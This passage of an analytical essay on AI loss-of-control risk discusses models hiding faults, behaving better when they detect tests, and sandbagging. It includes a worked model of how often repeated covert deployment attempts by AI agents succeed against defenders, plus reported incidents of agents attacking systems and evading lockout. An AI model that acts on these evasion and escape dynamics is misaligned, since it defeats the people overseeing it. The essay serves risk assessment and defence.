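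METR added that it might become more worried if future models showed far fewer faults, because those models might have learned to hide them. A model with fewer recorded incidents could be better behaved or better at avoiding detection, and developers can't tell which from the number of incidents alone.

### When models know they are being tested

Evaluation awareness, a model's recognition that it is or may be in a test, causes a similar problem. According to METR, AI systems are typically aware when people are testing them and choose to behave better. Good behaviour in a test is therefore weaker evidence of good behaviour elsewhere. METR has considered building highly realistic simulations, but isn't sure this is feasible. It is also exploring ways to detect when a model is thinking about being tested.

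Believing that it is being tested doesn't always make a model look better than it is. Mythos 5 might have been more careful if it hadn't persuaded itself that the real systems it attacked were part of a simulation.

A model that can detect when it is being tested can also score below its true ability, if it has a reason to do badly. Goemans and colleagues suggest training the model on examples of success, which would make it hard for the model to keep holding back. They admit that the training could fail if the examples didn't suit the model. This check is also much less useful for skills such as long-term deception, because researchers have few examples of success to train on.

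In Carlsmith's chain, evaluation awareness most affects the premises about what agents will want. If models can tell when they are being tested, years of good behaviour in tests should lower the probabilities of those premises much less than forecasters could once hope.

### How repeated attempts change a small chance

The following illustration uses invented numbers. Suppose a group of AI agents tries to set up a hidden deployment. Each attempt succeeds with probability s, and with probability d defenders catch the agents and end the whole effort. If neither happens, the agents can try again under the same conditions.

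Let P be the chance that they eventually succeed. They can succeed on the present attempt, or they can fail without anyone ending the effort, which puts them back where they started:

P = s + (1 − s − d) × P

Solving this for P gives:

P = s / (s + d)

If s is 1% and d is 10%, the agents eventually succeed 9% of the time. If d is only 0.1%, they succeed 91% of the time, though they are no more reliable than before.

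| Chance of success per attempt | Defenders end the effort in 10% of attempts | In 1% of attempts | In 0.1% of attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 50% | 91% | 99% |
| 1% | 9% | 50% | 91% |
| 0.1% | 1% | 9% | 50% |

Only the ratio of s to d matters, so making the agents ten times less reliable helps the defenders exactly as much as making the defenders ten times more likely to end the effort. Low reliability therefore protects people only if they notice failures and act on them.

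Noticing an attempt doesn't stop it unless defenders also shut down the agents. If defenders notice 10% of attempts but shut down the agents in only 1% of those cases, d is 0.1%, and the agents will probably succeed. OpenAI's staff had a chance to stop an ExploitGym run in June after a security alert, but decided they didn't need to.

Organisations that face the same agents can also differ greatly in their chance of detecting them. According to the timeline in 80,000 Hours' *'Warning shots' for AI*, Hugging Face had locked out the July agents six days before OpenAI's alarm went off.

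Time limits also help, even if nobody notices anything wrong. With s at 1% and d at 0.1%, the effort lasts about 91 attempts on average. If defenders stopped it after ten, by ending every run and wiping whatever the agents had left behind, the chance of success would be under 10% instead of 91%.

### What the calculation leaves out

Real attempts aren't independent. Some plans may be impossible, and agents that share a blind spot may keep choosing them. Suppose half of all plans never work, while the other half work in 2% of attempts. The average success rate is still 1%, but with d at 0.1% the chance of eventual success falls from 91% to 48%, because repeating an impossible plan doesn't help even when detection is rare.

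Defenders also learn. If they notice an attempt but don't completely stop it, they may fix a flaw or watch more closely, which lowers s and raises d for later attempts. But agents can learn from failure as well, and they may leave notes or stolen passwords for their successors. The calculation holds s and d fixed, so it can't show which side would improve faster.

Better agents would probably both raise s and lower d, because an agent that makes fewer mistakes gives defenders less to notice. Doubling s from 1% to 2% and halving d from 10% to 5% would raise the chance of eventual success from 9% to 29%. Forecasts that count only the increase in s therefore miss part of the effect of better reliability.

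The calculation also leaves out the possibility that, after the agents are caught, another group starts elsewhere, perhaps with a different company's model. If each effort had a 9% chance of success, ten independent efforts would have a 61% chance of at least one success. So a company that catches its own agents makes everyone much safer only if others learn from what happened.

Most importantly, nobody knows s or d for any step of a takeover. The calculation works best for small early steps, such as stealing a password, because agents may be able to fail repeatedly without anyone noticing. It works poorly for an attempt to seize a government, since people would notice a failure immediately and respond in force. An agent might therefore be quite likely to gain a foothold but have almost no chance of taking over.

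### How the three views read the same evidence

People who think the abilities are arriving fast can accept that agents fail most of the time. They expect the number of attempts to grow, and they doubt that companies notice enough of those attempts. The November forecasts strengthen their case, because agents that speed up AI research would also bring more reliable agents sooner.

People who think current systems are too weak to keep going would say that d is high wherever someone is actively looking, and can point to what happened once Hugging Face and OpenAI understood the attack. Those who emphasise institutions would add that organisations can choose how large d is, because a company decides what its agents can access, who reads the records and when a person must approve an action.

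Commentators have interpreted the July attack in ways that support each view. Cotra saw it as a huge jump towards takeover. *What We Knew Would Happen Is Happening* (2026), from the Institute for Security and Technology, placed it and two other incidents at Level 2 on the institute's scale of loss-of-control risk. Recorded Future's *The Hugging Face Incident Was a Governance Failure* argues that inflated claims can obscure how AI is really changing security. These interpretations conflict less than they seem to, because bad governance is one thing that would let a capable agent stay hidden.

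People can also interpret time horizons differently. The forum post *METR Time Horizons* argues that, if horizons are growing tenfold a year, at least one of three things must be true: the benchmarks will reach their limit without AI becoming generally capable, growth will soon slow down, or human-level AI will arrive in the late 2020s. The post predicted a slowdown in 2026 or 2027. METR's November results showed no sign of one, although METR had also changed the tasks. These results make a slowdown less likely but hardly help us choose between the other two possibilities.

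People who expect danger soon should become less worried if agents with large budgets repeatedly fail to stay hidden from a security team that is free to investigate and change its methods. They should also reconsider if the speed-up in AI research turns out to be limited to tasks with clear answers.

The clearest warning for people who rely on the weakness of current systems would be an agent that kept its access for weeks after defenders started trying to remove it, or that paid for its own computers and moved to them before anyone could shut it down. They should also worry if visible misbehaviour fell sharply and nobody could attribute the fall to better training.

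The institutional view would be much weaker if companies and governments gave agents control of weapons, large payments or their own monitoring without first seeing them work reliably in less important jobs. It would also lose one of its best arguments if agents began to write research papers that expert reviewers accepted. But if very capable open-weight models spread during 2027 and defenders kept the damage manageable, people who hold the other two views should put more trust in institutions.

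Much of this evidence will come from inside AI companies. METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* asks whether training might be suppressing signs of worse misalignment, whether a company's agents could get away with serious harm, and how much AI is speeding up the company's research. The second question is close to asking what d is. A company could estimate d by secretly having its agents try to break rules in harmless ways during ordinary work, and then publish how many attempts its staff noticed and how many they stopped.
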